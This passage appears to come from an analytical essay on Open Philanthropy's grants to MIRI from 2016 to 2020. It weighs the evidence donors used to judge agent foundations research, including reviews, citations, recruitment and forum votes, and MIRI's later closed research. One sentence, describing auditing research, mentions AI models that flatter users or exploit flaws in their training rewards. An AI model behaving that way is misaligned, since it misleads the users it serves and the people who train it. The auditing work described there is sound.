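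Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten of those years have passed, and today's leading AI systems all use deep learning, so it now looks much more likely than it did then that deep learning will produce transformative AI within the 20 years.

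Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. He had also thought about the relevant questions the longest, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand better than the others how MIRI's work could help. This made Open Philanthropy less confident in its verdict. A donor could discount Christiano's opinion a little because he had collaborated with MIRI, although Open Philanthropy had tried to keep his papers out of the review.

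Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending additional time on fundraising if MIRI had two years of reserves and a budget of $3–4 million a year, up from about $2 million. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of the gap and let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy declined to give that much, mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations.

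Open Philanthropy still had several reasons to give something. The research might be very valuable if Open Philanthropy's assessment was wrong, and few other funders would support it. MIRI had also begun a machine-learning agenda that might prove more useful. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to increase the number and variety of people working on AI safety. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for describing the alignment problem early and in detail, in writing dating back to at least 2001. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them.

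However, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and that only one staff member, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy thought there was a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly as a signal, since this was about what it expected to give to strong academic researchers, though not the very strongest. But it said it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be as valuable as theirs. The grant therefore paid partly for MIRI's past contributions and its influence on other people, and other donors would have been mistaken to treat it as an endorsement of the mathematics.

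### Whether the 2017 grant met the conditions

In 2016 Open Philanthropy told MIRI that there was a strong chance of renewal after one year, and set no research target for this. After two years, it was likely to carry out a more thorough reassessment. To renew the grant then, it expected to need at least one of the following:

- a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, and one that was easier to evaluate
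- impressive results from the machine-learning agenda
- some new kind of positive impact

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the rate of the first grant. The total was also more than the $3 million over two years that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

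Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction, by a reviewer it did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation among machine-learning researchers, and at least one close adviser rated the reviewer as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It would not generally have given a similar grant to just any research group because of one such review, but this one added to its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI.

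The other reason for the increase was Open Philanthropy's wider grantmaking in AI safety, not MIRI's results. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. By 2017 it had made several more and worried less about this.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research because of the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

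A renewal after one year was consistent with what Open Philanthropy had said in 2016, but the size and length of the grant are harder to reconcile with it. Open Philanthropy committed three years of funding about a year before the reassessment was due, and its stated reasons included neither results from the machine-learning agenda nor a new kind of impact. The remaining condition concerned relevance, and on the published evidence MIRI had met it only in part. The review of logical induction mainly addressed Open Philanthropy's difficulty in judging the technical quality of MIRI's work. It may also have persuaded Open Philanthropy that the work was more likely to matter, but other people can't easily evaluate a case for relevance that rests on an anonymous expert's enthusiasm.

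The decision is still defensible, because a funder that makes many risky grants can reasonably support research that will probably fail if success would be extremely valuable. Logical induction was also a much better result than the papers the outsiders had reviewed, and Open Philanthropy would have been stubborn to ignore it. But Open Philanthropy had already used the argument about a small chance of great value to justify the $500,000. It justified the increase by changing its opinion of how large that chance was, which it had found so difficult to estimate.

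Dewey was more cautious in his 2017 critique. He wanted enough of this research to continue that its supporters could show it mattered, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for this. He was ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to expand it.

The grant was general support, so MIRI did not have to spend it on the kind of research the anonymous reviewer had praised. MIRI moved its main effort to the engineering-heavy programme in the same year, so the grant helped to pay for engineering even though it had been awarded in large part because of a theorem.

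### The committee's grants in 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy used a different process for the next two grants. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support investigated them, and Open Philanthropy set the amounts by combining the committee members' judgements.

| Awarded | Amount | Period | Average per year | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | $500,000 | MIRI's wider contributions, and uncertainty about the negative assessment |
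| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1.25 million | One very positive review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | $1.33 million | The committee's combined judgement |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $3.85 million | The committee's combined judgement |

The 2019 grant supplemented the 2017 grant, which was still running, and together they provided about $2.6 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), MIRI planned to spend the new money on alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. The amount includes money Open Philanthropy added in November 2019.

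Open Philanthropy explained both grants in almost the same way. It said that it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages of supporting MIRI much as it had before, and that the committee's judgements determined the amount. It did not mention a new review of MIRI's research or the reassessment it had planned for about 2018. It also did not explain why similar considerations now justified nearly three times as much money per year as in 2019. The committee may have had good reasons, but other donors could learn far less from its decision than from the long account of 2016, because they could not see what its members thought of the mathematics or the engineering.

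The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. MIRI said this left it in an unexpectedly good position to expand its research team. Eight months later, it announced that its 2017 programme had largely failed.

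Good Ventures gave most of the money, $6,243,750 according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). The other $1.46 million was to come through a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with the partnership and found other funders for his share, so MIRI received the same amount.

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy gave MIRI any general support after 2020. In a 2025 version of its page on the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy linked to MIRI's 2017 and 2020 general-support grants and to a separate $150,000 grant for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. It linked to no later grant, but this is only weak evidence that support had ended, because it also left out the $500,000 grant from 2016. MIRI's revenue in 2024 was $1.53 million, so a new grant that year close to the size of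 the 2020 one is unlikely. Open Philanthropy did not announce or explain an end to its funding in its accounts of the four general-support grants, so donors cannot tell from them whether it had changed its mind about MIRI's research.

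## The signs by which donors judged progress

Nobody could observe whether agent foundations research was making future AI systems safer, so donors had to judge it by indirect signs. Open Philanthropy relied on expert reviews in 2016 and largely on one expert's enthusiasm in 2017. A donor could also count publications, citations or new staff, ask the researchers whether they felt less confused, or see how readers of online forums responded.

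### Expert reviews

Reviewers can usually judge whether a proof is correct and how hard it was to find. Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers to describe difficulty in concrete terms, for example by saying whether a graduate student in their department could make similar progress in a month. But a theorem's difficulty does not determine how useful or important it is.

It is also hard to find one person who can judge both the mathematics and its relevance. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reasoning programs knew the technical field well, but Open Philanthropy asked only its own advisers whether the work would make AI safer. Both advisers who reviewed that paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality.

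MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. A donor who believes this can calculate how little a cool review should change their mind. Suppose the donor starts with a 20 per cent belief that MIRI has made substantial progress. Suppose also that a reviewer responds coolly 85 per cent of the time if it has, and 95 per cent of the time if it has not. After a cool review, the chance that MIRI has made progress is

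(0.20 × 0.85) / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.17 / 0.93 ≈ 18%

The donor's belief falls by only two percentage points. A warm review would raise it to 43 per cent, but on these assumptions the chance of getting one is 7 per cent. The donor will probably learn very little from commissioning the review, but has a small chance of learning a lot.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends most on the 85 per cent. If the donor thinks real progress would impress half of all reviewers, a cool review reduces the belief to 12 per cent. On the original numbers, ten cool reviews would reduce it to about 8 per cent if the reviewers' reactions were independent. But MIRI attributed the cool reception to reviewers having too little time to discuss the work. That would affect all ten, so their reactions would not be independent.

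### How well reviews predict later value

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 10 per cent of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that a second committee would have accepted only about half of the accepted papers. A committee choosing at random would have accepted a quarter of them.

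The organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, later compared the reviewers' scores with citations. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they concluded that among high-scoring papers, scores were a poor guide to later influence. For accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was about 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was probably low partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which left little variation to compare. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 rejected papers to where they eventually appeared, and found a correlation among those.

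Reviewers of grant proposals do somewhat better. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, and better scores were still associated with better results after Li and Agha allowed for each applicant's record and institution.

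So a donor should not ignore expert reviews. But these studies measure value largely by citations, which are themselves a proxy. They also cover fields where researchers mostly agree on what good work looks like, which was not true of agent foundations.

Reviewers also seem to be harder on risky and unusual work. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) measured the riskiness of NIH grants in four ways, including how far the researchers had moved from their own earlier work and how much they stood out from their field. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates. The penalty was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger for more novel research. In an experiment in *Peer review* (2022), researchers gave reviewers mock comments on grant proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses the comments mentioned.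 A proposal's risks predicted the reviewers' scores better than its strengths did.

These findings make MIRI's forecast more believable, because they suggest that good but unusual work often gets cool reviews. They aren't evidence that MIRI's work was good, since reviewers who dislike risk will also be cool towards risky work that deserves to fail.

### One enthusiastic expert

A funder that consults enough people will eventually find someone who likes the work. Suppose that twelve people read some research that deserves no enthusiasm, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming enthusiastic anyway. The chance that at least one of them does is

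1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

This simple model leaves out the reader's standing, and it does not say how often good research excites people. To include both, suppose again that the donor starts with a 20 per cent belief in progress, and that real progress excites each reader half the time:

| What the donor learns | Chance if there is progress | Chance if there is none | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
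| At least one of twelve ordinary readers is enthusiastic | over 99% | 72% | 26% |
| One ordinary reader, chosen beforehand, is enthusiastic | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| One expert who is rarely enthusiastic without good reason, chosen beforehand, is enthusiastic | 50% | 2% | 86% |

An enthusiastic review can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on who wrote it and how many other people the funder asked. Open Philanthropy stressed its reviewer's outstanding reputation in machine learning, which is a reason to use something like the last row. But it did not say how many researchers of similar standing had looked at logical induction without becoming excited. An excellent judge of machine learning may also be unable to tell whether a theory of ideal reasoning will make AI safe.

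There is a good argument for taking a lone enthusiastic reviewer seriously. *Choose Your Moments* points out that funding agencies typically rank proposals by a simple average of review scores. Novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores, so averaging works against them. For example, a proposal that one reviewer loves and three dislike will usually lose to one that all four find acceptable, even if the first is more likely to be extremely valuable.

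MIRI had also partly predicted this pattern. Before the 2016 reviews, Soares wrote that it would take "a fairly peculiar person" to find "Asymptotic Convergence" really exciting by itself. He expected the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, or someone of similar calibre, to be at least a little excited by seeing it alongside "Inductive Coherence". An outstanding researcher did later become excited about logical induction, which grew out of those two papers. This modestly supports MIRI's view of its own work, because Soares made the prediction before he knew how anyone would react.

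### Publications and citations

When a journal publishes a paper, a donor learns that some referees considered it sound and interesting. Citations show that other researchers found it worth mentioning. Both signs are easy to count, but they appear slowly for unusual work.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) that novel papers usually appear in less influential journals. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016) reports that highly novel papers appear in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, is 18 per cent lower than for comparable papers.

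Recognition also comes late for novel papers. VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science* reports that highly novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited during their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel papers take at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. They are also highly cited only outside their home field, so a donor who asks only specialists may miss their importance.

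Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI lasted one to three years, too short for citations to be much use if agent foundations followed this pattern. Even when the Agent Foundations team left in June 2024, less than eight years had passed since logical induction was published.

But a donor can't treat a lack of citations as a sign of overlooked importance. According to Social Science Space, a highly novel paper has 40 per cent higher odds than a comparable paper of becoming a "big hit", among the top 1 per cent most cited in its field and year. If the comparable paper has a 1 per cent chance, the novel one has about 1.4 per cent, and almost all novel papers still don't become big hits.

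### New staff

Growth in staff shows that an organisation can raise money and attract people, but a team can double in size without proving anything useful. According to Open Philanthropy, the larger budget that Soares wanted in 2016 would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. Donors who counted these staff would mostly have learned how MIRI had spent their money.

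A new hire is a better sign of progress when the researcher gave up a good job to join, since that person has probably examined the work closely. Even then, the researcher may have joined because they care about the cause or like their future colleagues.

MIRI hoped to use any money beyond that budget to offer $5 million in prizes for open technical questions in AI safety. A prize rewards results more directly than a salary does, because only someone who answers the question receives it. MIRI would still have had to choose questions whose answers mattered.

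### Researchers who feel less confused

Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy that progress in AI safety at that stage mainly looked like progress in conceptual clarity. His example was an AI system's off switch. At first, people joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Later, they recognise a specific unsolved problem, called utility indifference: how to design a system that has no preference about whether people press the switch, and so no reason to stop them. Next, somebody solves the problem for an ideal system with unlimited computing power. Much later, somebody solves it for real machine-learning techniques.

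The researcher Stuart Armstrong's early proposal for utility indifference completely failed to work, according to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because a student who had seen it would know there was a problem to solve before building such a system.

An outsider can partly check this kind of progress by asking whether newcomers can now state the problem exactly and explain why earlier proposals failed. But researchers may also feel less confused only because they have got used to a particular way of thinking, and they can discuss a problem clearly while sharing the same mistaken assumptions.

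Donors may not want to fund this kind of progress, even when it is real. Soares gave a 45 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy's advisers would consider "Inductive Coherence" good progress on MIRI's own agenda, but only 20 per cent that they would consider it good progress on reducing AI risk. For Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, his figures were 50 and 15 per cent. He expected outsiders to find it much easier to see progress towards MIRI's goals than to see why those goals mattered.

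Soares acknowledged that mathematical intuitions are very difficult to explain. He hoped outsiders would find MIRI's intuitions easier to judge as it built up a record of solving, or failing to solve, the problems it had chosen. Such a record is better evidence than the researchers' own reports. A record of success would show that they were good at solving these problems, but a donor would still need another reason to think the solutions would make AI safer.

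### Votes on forums

Donors can easily see how popular a post or comment is on LessWrong, where readers vote them up or down, but the votes are much harder to interpret. *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, August 2025) explains why the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. The post reached a score of 114, and its highest-scoring comment, with 44, came from an outsider to AI safety who thought that agent foundations did not make sense.

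The critic began by praising the post for attempting a difficult explanation. Some readers may have voted for the post for the same reason, and others because they agreed with it, learned something or enjoyed the argument. The scores do not show that supporters outnumbered critics, because more people usually read a post than read its comments.

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, and many of its users already share MIRI's concerns, so the work's popularity there is not independent support for it. No published study seems to have tested whether LessWrong scores predict how valuable research turns out to be.

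### Whether great theories also looked unimpressive

MIRI's defenders can reply that most of these signs would not have identified important past theories. Yudkowsky expected the best ideas to look obvious in hindsight. He pointed to Pearl's causal models, whose central idea is simple although many proofs about them are complicated. Soares compared MIRI's choice of problems to pulling on a loose thread to see where it leads, an approach he thought had produced many breakthroughs in mathematics and science.

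In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, the commenter aysja listed more successes that came from thinking rather than experiment. They included Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing machines, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose structure does not simply repeat.

The list was part of a reply to the critic, who had objected that people choose such examples from the successes and forget the pure mathematics that never has a practical use. Suppose a defender can name 20 great theories that began this way. The list would be the same whether researchers had made 40 such attempts, which would give a new one a 50 per cent chance of success on past form, or 20,000, which would give it a 0.1 per cent chance.

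Alex_Altair's defender agreed that this happens, but argued that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few successful theories have been valuable enough to make up for many failures. This is a reasonable argument for funding some theory. The critic replied that scientists learn from a failed experiment what to abandon, whereas a theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment could keep proving theorems about the wrong model indefinitely. Einstein and Schrödinger did not have this problem for long, because other scientists could check their predictions.

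Much of the disagreement is about which successes agent foundations resembles. The post compares it to computer science, where people need some experience of computing machines to ask the right questions but can then work out a lot of the theory without experiments. The critic suspected that computation was unusually easy to capture in simple mathematics. Ngo raised a similar doubt by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness.

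The historical examples show that theory without experiments sometimes works. But donors can't use them to judge how likely this particular theory is to work, because that depends on whether agency is more like computation or more like evolutionary fitness.

### Tests that theorists could face now

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than other kinds, especially when people can check it with experiments and formal methods. Agent foundations research is well suited to formal methods but hard to test with experiments.

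Altair wrote that he could not experiment on powerful agents because they did not exist yet. The critic replied that people and language models do exist and behave like agents in some ways but not in others, and that a good theory of agency should predict which ways. If a theory predicted nothing about either people or current AI, the critic saw little reason to trust its predictions about the first very powerful AI systems.

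The Alignment Project, a programme of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a related goal, a theory good enough to anticipate what a given training set-up will produce. Researchers already know that networks sometimes gain abilities suddenly, but they lack a concise theory that predicts this from the small adjustments made during training. A researcher could publish a prediction, train a small network and find out within days or weeks whether it was right. MIRI's supporters would point out that success on a small network might not carry over to a far more capable one. But repeated failures would still give a donor a reason to stop believing the theory.

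Researchers who audit AI models already use a test of this kind. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* describes three AI agents that look for problems in other models, such as flattering users or exploiting mistakes in how their training rewarded them. The researchers ran the agents many times with different sets of tools and measured which tools most improved the agents' success rate. A theorist who claims to understand what makes a system pursue a goal could build a tool based on that understanding and test whether it helps auditors find more problems.

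A donor can also look for people who use the theory in their own work. Such use is more convincing than praise because it takes time. In 2016, the outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper recommended something similar, that they apply their method to a specific software system and show a benefit that expert programmers could understand without having used proof-checking software.

Wyeth and Hutter's theorems about AIXI and Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent are examples of such use, but both groups set out to study those ideas. The evidence would be stronger if AI developers with a safety problem tried several methods and chose one from agent foundations because it worked best.

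## People and community as a second reason to give

A donor who doubted the value of MIRI's theorems could still support it for bringing able people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave partly for this reason in 2016, and MIRI had made the argument in 2015. Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, had told MIRI that he thought AI was a real concern but had "no idea" whether MIRI were the right people to work on it. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015), a reply to him and another questioner, lists three kinds of accomplishment: describing important alignment problems, starting work on them, and getting people interested in MIRI's research and mission.

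MIRI advised donors who wanted detailed independent assessments to wait for academics to respond, which it expected to take a year or two. Meanwhile, they could look at MIRI's publications and how prominent its ideas had become. For example, the leading AI textbook had cited Yudkowsky in 2009, and Jaan Tallinn named MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk. This was fair evidence that MIRI could draw attention to the problem, but not that the mathematics would help solve it, because a mistaken theory can also attract talented people.

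### How MIRI brought people in

MIRI's community is older than its mathematical agenda. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the creation of LessWrong and the "Sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays about reasoning, to 2006–2009. The readers who gathered around them became known as rationalists. This work was already finished by 2015, so a donor who gave that year was not paying for it.

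MIRI also gave substantial early support to two training organisations, as Open Philanthropy noted in 2016. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and SPARC is a summer programme for mathematically gifted secondary-school students. MIRI had recruitment programmes as well, and ran some of them jointly with CFAR:

| Programme | Participants | Reported results |
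|---|---|---|
| Summer fellows, from 2015 | Mainly mathematicians; three weeks in 2015 | Scott Garrabrant joined MIRI the same year |
| Engineering trials, 2017 | Software engineers, for a summer | One hire |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), from 2018 | Mainly programmers, for four or five days | 12 people in safety jobs or internships by December 2019 |
| Retraining project, from 2018 | Programmers and other technical people, for three to six months | Two people finished, and one got an AI safety job |

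MIRI also planned to spend part of Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant on internships.

The AIRCS workshops became MIRI's main source of new staff. They were free to attend, and about half the material was on reasoning and half on alignment. MIRI (2019) reported that it ran eight workshops that year and planned ten for 2020, and that its research team had grown by eight people in two years. By 2023, MIRI had no more workshops planned.

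MIRI could probably have hired few of these recruits for agent foundations. It explained that it used to hire only people whose research taste matched its own extremely closely. It could relax this rule for the newer, engineering-heavy work, where researchers had more guidance about what to try next.

Open Philanthropy paid for the retraining project with a separate grant. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) records $150,000 for stipends and guidance, so that programmers could leave their jobs and prepare for safety work full-time. Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, later reported that three people had received money. The two who had finished had each reproduced the results of several machine-learning papers. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other took a data science job and still hoped to enter the field. Three people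 are too few to judge the project by, but the early results were known within months.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 242 people who worked on long-term risks, or hoped to, what had helped them most, and 217 answered. Open Philanthropy and its advisers had chosen people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, mainly people they had become aware of since mid-2017. Eli Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) reports that 61 per cent had studied at one of 15 leading universities.

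The respondents first listed whatever in their lives had increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important factors. Later they rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups. An influence earned 10 points for "helped me a lot", 3 for "helped" and 1 for "slightly helped". Influences that had hindered someone lost points on the same scale. Rose also calculated results that gave more weight to people whose careers seemed more valuable.

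Seven influences did well on most measures, according to Rose:

- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can
- that movement's local and university groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford
- the writings of Nick Bostrom
- the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer
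- the writings of Yudkowsky

CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI did well on some measures but not others. MIRI was one of the 34, but Rose put it in neither group.

MIRI deserves more credit than this ranking suggests, because it helped start CFAR and Yudkowsky was one of MIRI's founders and senior researchers. But little of that credit belongs to agent foundations, because Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences years before mathematics became MIRI's priority, and CFAR's ordinary workshops did not depend on MIRI's theorems.

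The best-rated influence received about 40 times as many points as the worst, whereas Rose had thought beforehand that a few efforts might matter more than 100 times as much as the rest. No influence received more than 10 per cent of the total. With so many influences at work, a person who missed one would often have met another.

The survey has serious limits. CFAR came fourth in the unweighted ranking even though fewer than 16 people named it among their four most important factors. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth gave inconsistent answers to two versions of the question. Some of the advisers who suggested people to survey worked at organisations on the list. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support, whose judgements had set the size of MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants, helped decide how much weight to give each respondent. Rose also warned that the data consist mainly of success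 stories, so they contain hardly anyone who considered this work and was put off.

Open Philanthropy could not have used the survey to decide on its four general-support grants to MIRI, because it awarded the last of them in February 2020.

### What individual careers show

CFAR (2019) tried to trace its effect on careers. It counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop, and CFAR claimed a causal role in "at least 15" of the careers. Attendance is weak evidence that the workshops influenced someone's career, because people who already care about alignment are more likely to attend.

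CFAR also claimed a role in 9 of the 12 cases in which AIRCS participants took safety jobs or internships, though 3 of the 12 had already left those positions. It admitted that neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened without the workshops.

*Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) includes estimates from some alumni of how much CFAR affected their chances of joining MIRI. Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher, guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30 to 60 per cent. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that she would never have joined without CFAR. If these guesses are right, the expected gain was 0.3 of a researcher in LaVictoire's case and between 0.1 and 0.5 in Taylor's, so counting each as one full recruit would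 overstate CFAR's effect by a factor of between two and ten.

Garrabrant thought he would most likely have joined MIRI anyway, about six months later, although he might have taken a university post instead. After the 2015 summer programme he finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI in December. He led the work on logical induction, which appeared the following year, so starting even six months earlier may have mattered.

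Victoria Krakovna took a longer route to DeepMind, starting in 2011 when she attended a forerunner of CFAR's workshops. There she met rationalists from Boston, where she was about to start a doctorate. She helped set up a shared house in Boston and through it met Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, with whom she co-founded the Future of Life Institute. She met DeepMind's leaders at the institute's January 2015 conference and later joined the company's safety team. She guessed that she would have been less likely to work on AI safety without the Boston community, and less likely to become heavily involved in that community without CFAR. She did not cite MIRI's mathematics as an influence.

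Ramana Kumar's career is more closely connected to the mathematics. He and Benya Fallenstein wrote the 2015 paper on self-reasoning programs, and by 2019 he worked at DeepMind and was also a MIRI research associate, though this sequence does not show that the paper led to the job. CFAR also reported that AIRCS graduates had gone to FHI, OpenAI's alignment team and Ought, another alignment organisation.

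People also moved to MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI generally did not draw safety researchers away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI labs. Taylor, however, had been planning to do machine-learning research at Google, hoping to have some effect on safety. Evan Hubinger and Jeremy Schlatter, two of the new staff MIRI announced in 2019, had previously worked at OpenAI, Hubinger as an intern. A full estimate of MIRI's effect would subtract what its recruits would have achieved elsewhere.

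### Whether donors could pay for people directly

Some of MIRI's mathematicians joined partly because of its mathematical research. Garrabrant had made progress on its problems as a graduate student, and Fallenstein had collaborated with MIRI while at the University of Vienna. A training programme without this research might not have reached them. This reasoning applies much less to the programmers who came through AIRCS or the retraining project.

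In 2015 MIRI told donors that there were few direct ways to bring new people into the field. This was a good reason to support MIRI then, but it weakened as alternatives appeared. By 2020 Open Philanthropy was asking its survey respondents about mentoring, scholarships, coaching and courses, none of which required funding agent foundations. Rose found no single programme that everyone wanted.

Donors can now support large fellowships. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes MATS, an AI safety fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each intake. A donor to the fellowship doesn't have to bet on one research agenda, though the mentors' research still needs funding.

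The evidence for fellowships shares some weaknesses with the evidence for MIRI's programmes. MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 survey, mostly from engaged or successful alumni, who judged for themselves how much the fellowship had helped. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, reports that over 10 per cent went on to another fellowship. Some alumni also end up making AI more capable. MATS reports that two work at Anthropic on pretraining, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, though one also works on alignment.

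Suppose, to use invented numbers, that $1 million brings ten people into AI safety if it goes to a fellowship and four if it goes to MIRI. A donor who values the recruits equally should choose MIRI only if its research is worth more than the six recruits lost. If MIRI brought in no one, its research would have to be worth more than ten recruits. Recruitment therefore reduces how valuable the research has to be, but the donor still has to judge whether it is valuable enough.

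The value of the recruits may also depend on the research. CFAR acknowledged that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research programmes, and advised anyone who thought little of that research to lower their estimate of CFAR. By December 2019 MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. A year later, its leaders judged that the programme behind most of this recruitment had largely failed. The recruits may have learned a lot and done valuable work afterwards, but a donor can't count them as a benefit independent of MIRI's choice of research.

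### People whom MIRI put off or wore out

Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had also driven people away, because mainstream AI researchers feared being associated with MIRI if they worked on safety. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff. MIRI had explained some of the resistance it met differently. It wrote in 2015 that reviewers had more than once called its results interesting but rejected a paper because the AI motivation was "just too strange".

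The 2020 survey somewhat supports Open Philanthropy's concern. Rose classified 10 of the 34 influences as connected with the rationalist community, and on average these 10 drew negative reactions more often than the others. But there were exceptions, and respondents said some of these 10 had done a lot of good overall.

Running the programmes was hard on staff. CFAR reported that 5 of the 13 long-term employees who had left did so in substantial part because of burnout. During workshops, staff worked nearly all their waking hours. When a reader suggested hiring more people to handle logistics, a former employee who had left "fairly burnt" in 2018 replied that the problem had little to do with that. CFAR was considering alternating three months of work with a month's break.

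The AIRCS workshops were also awkward for some participants because MIRI used them to assess job candidates. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a rejected candidate suggested that MIRI warn applicants about this. The recruiter replied that he thought he already did, and was somewhat surprised that the candidate hadn't expected it.

### Whether the argument protects weak research

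If a funder values MIRI for its people regardless of what the research finds, MIRI has less reason to show that the research works. Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of its grant leaves unclear whether renewal depended on the research. Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research's value. But its list of conditions for renewal also allowed for some other kind of positive impact, so MIRI could have qualified under that wording through recruitment alone.

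Open Philanthropy also reasoned that MIRI had done good in ways that were hard to predict, and would probably do so again. This is plausible, given MIRI's early role in CFAR and in describing the alignment problem. But disappointing mathematical results could not count against this argument, so a funder could keep waiting indefinitely for an unforeseen benefit.

In 2012, Karnofsky wanted measurable goals from MIRI. He later wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that his views had changed dramatically on three related subjects: the importance of AI risk, the potential of the people and ideas connected with effective altruism, and how much weight to give to metrics and feedback loops. He may have been right to change his mind about all three, but a funder who trusts the researchers more and relies less on measurement is also likely to take longer to notice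 that their work is failing.

Open Philanthropy considered the mathematics as well as the people, and its opinion of the mathematics strongly affected the size of the 2016 and 2017 grants. Other donors cannot tell how much recruitment counted in the later grants.

General support paid for the workshops and the mathematics together, so a good year for one could make up for a bad year for the other. The retraining grant avoided this problem because it paid only for recruitment, and Open Philanthropy could judge it by what happened to the recruits.

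## Closed research and what donors could no longer see

From 2017 MIRI hired programmers mainly for an engineering-heavy programme whose results it kept private. Donors could find out roughly what the programme was for, how many people MIRI had hired and how much it was spending, but they could not read the research.

### An alternative to gradient descent

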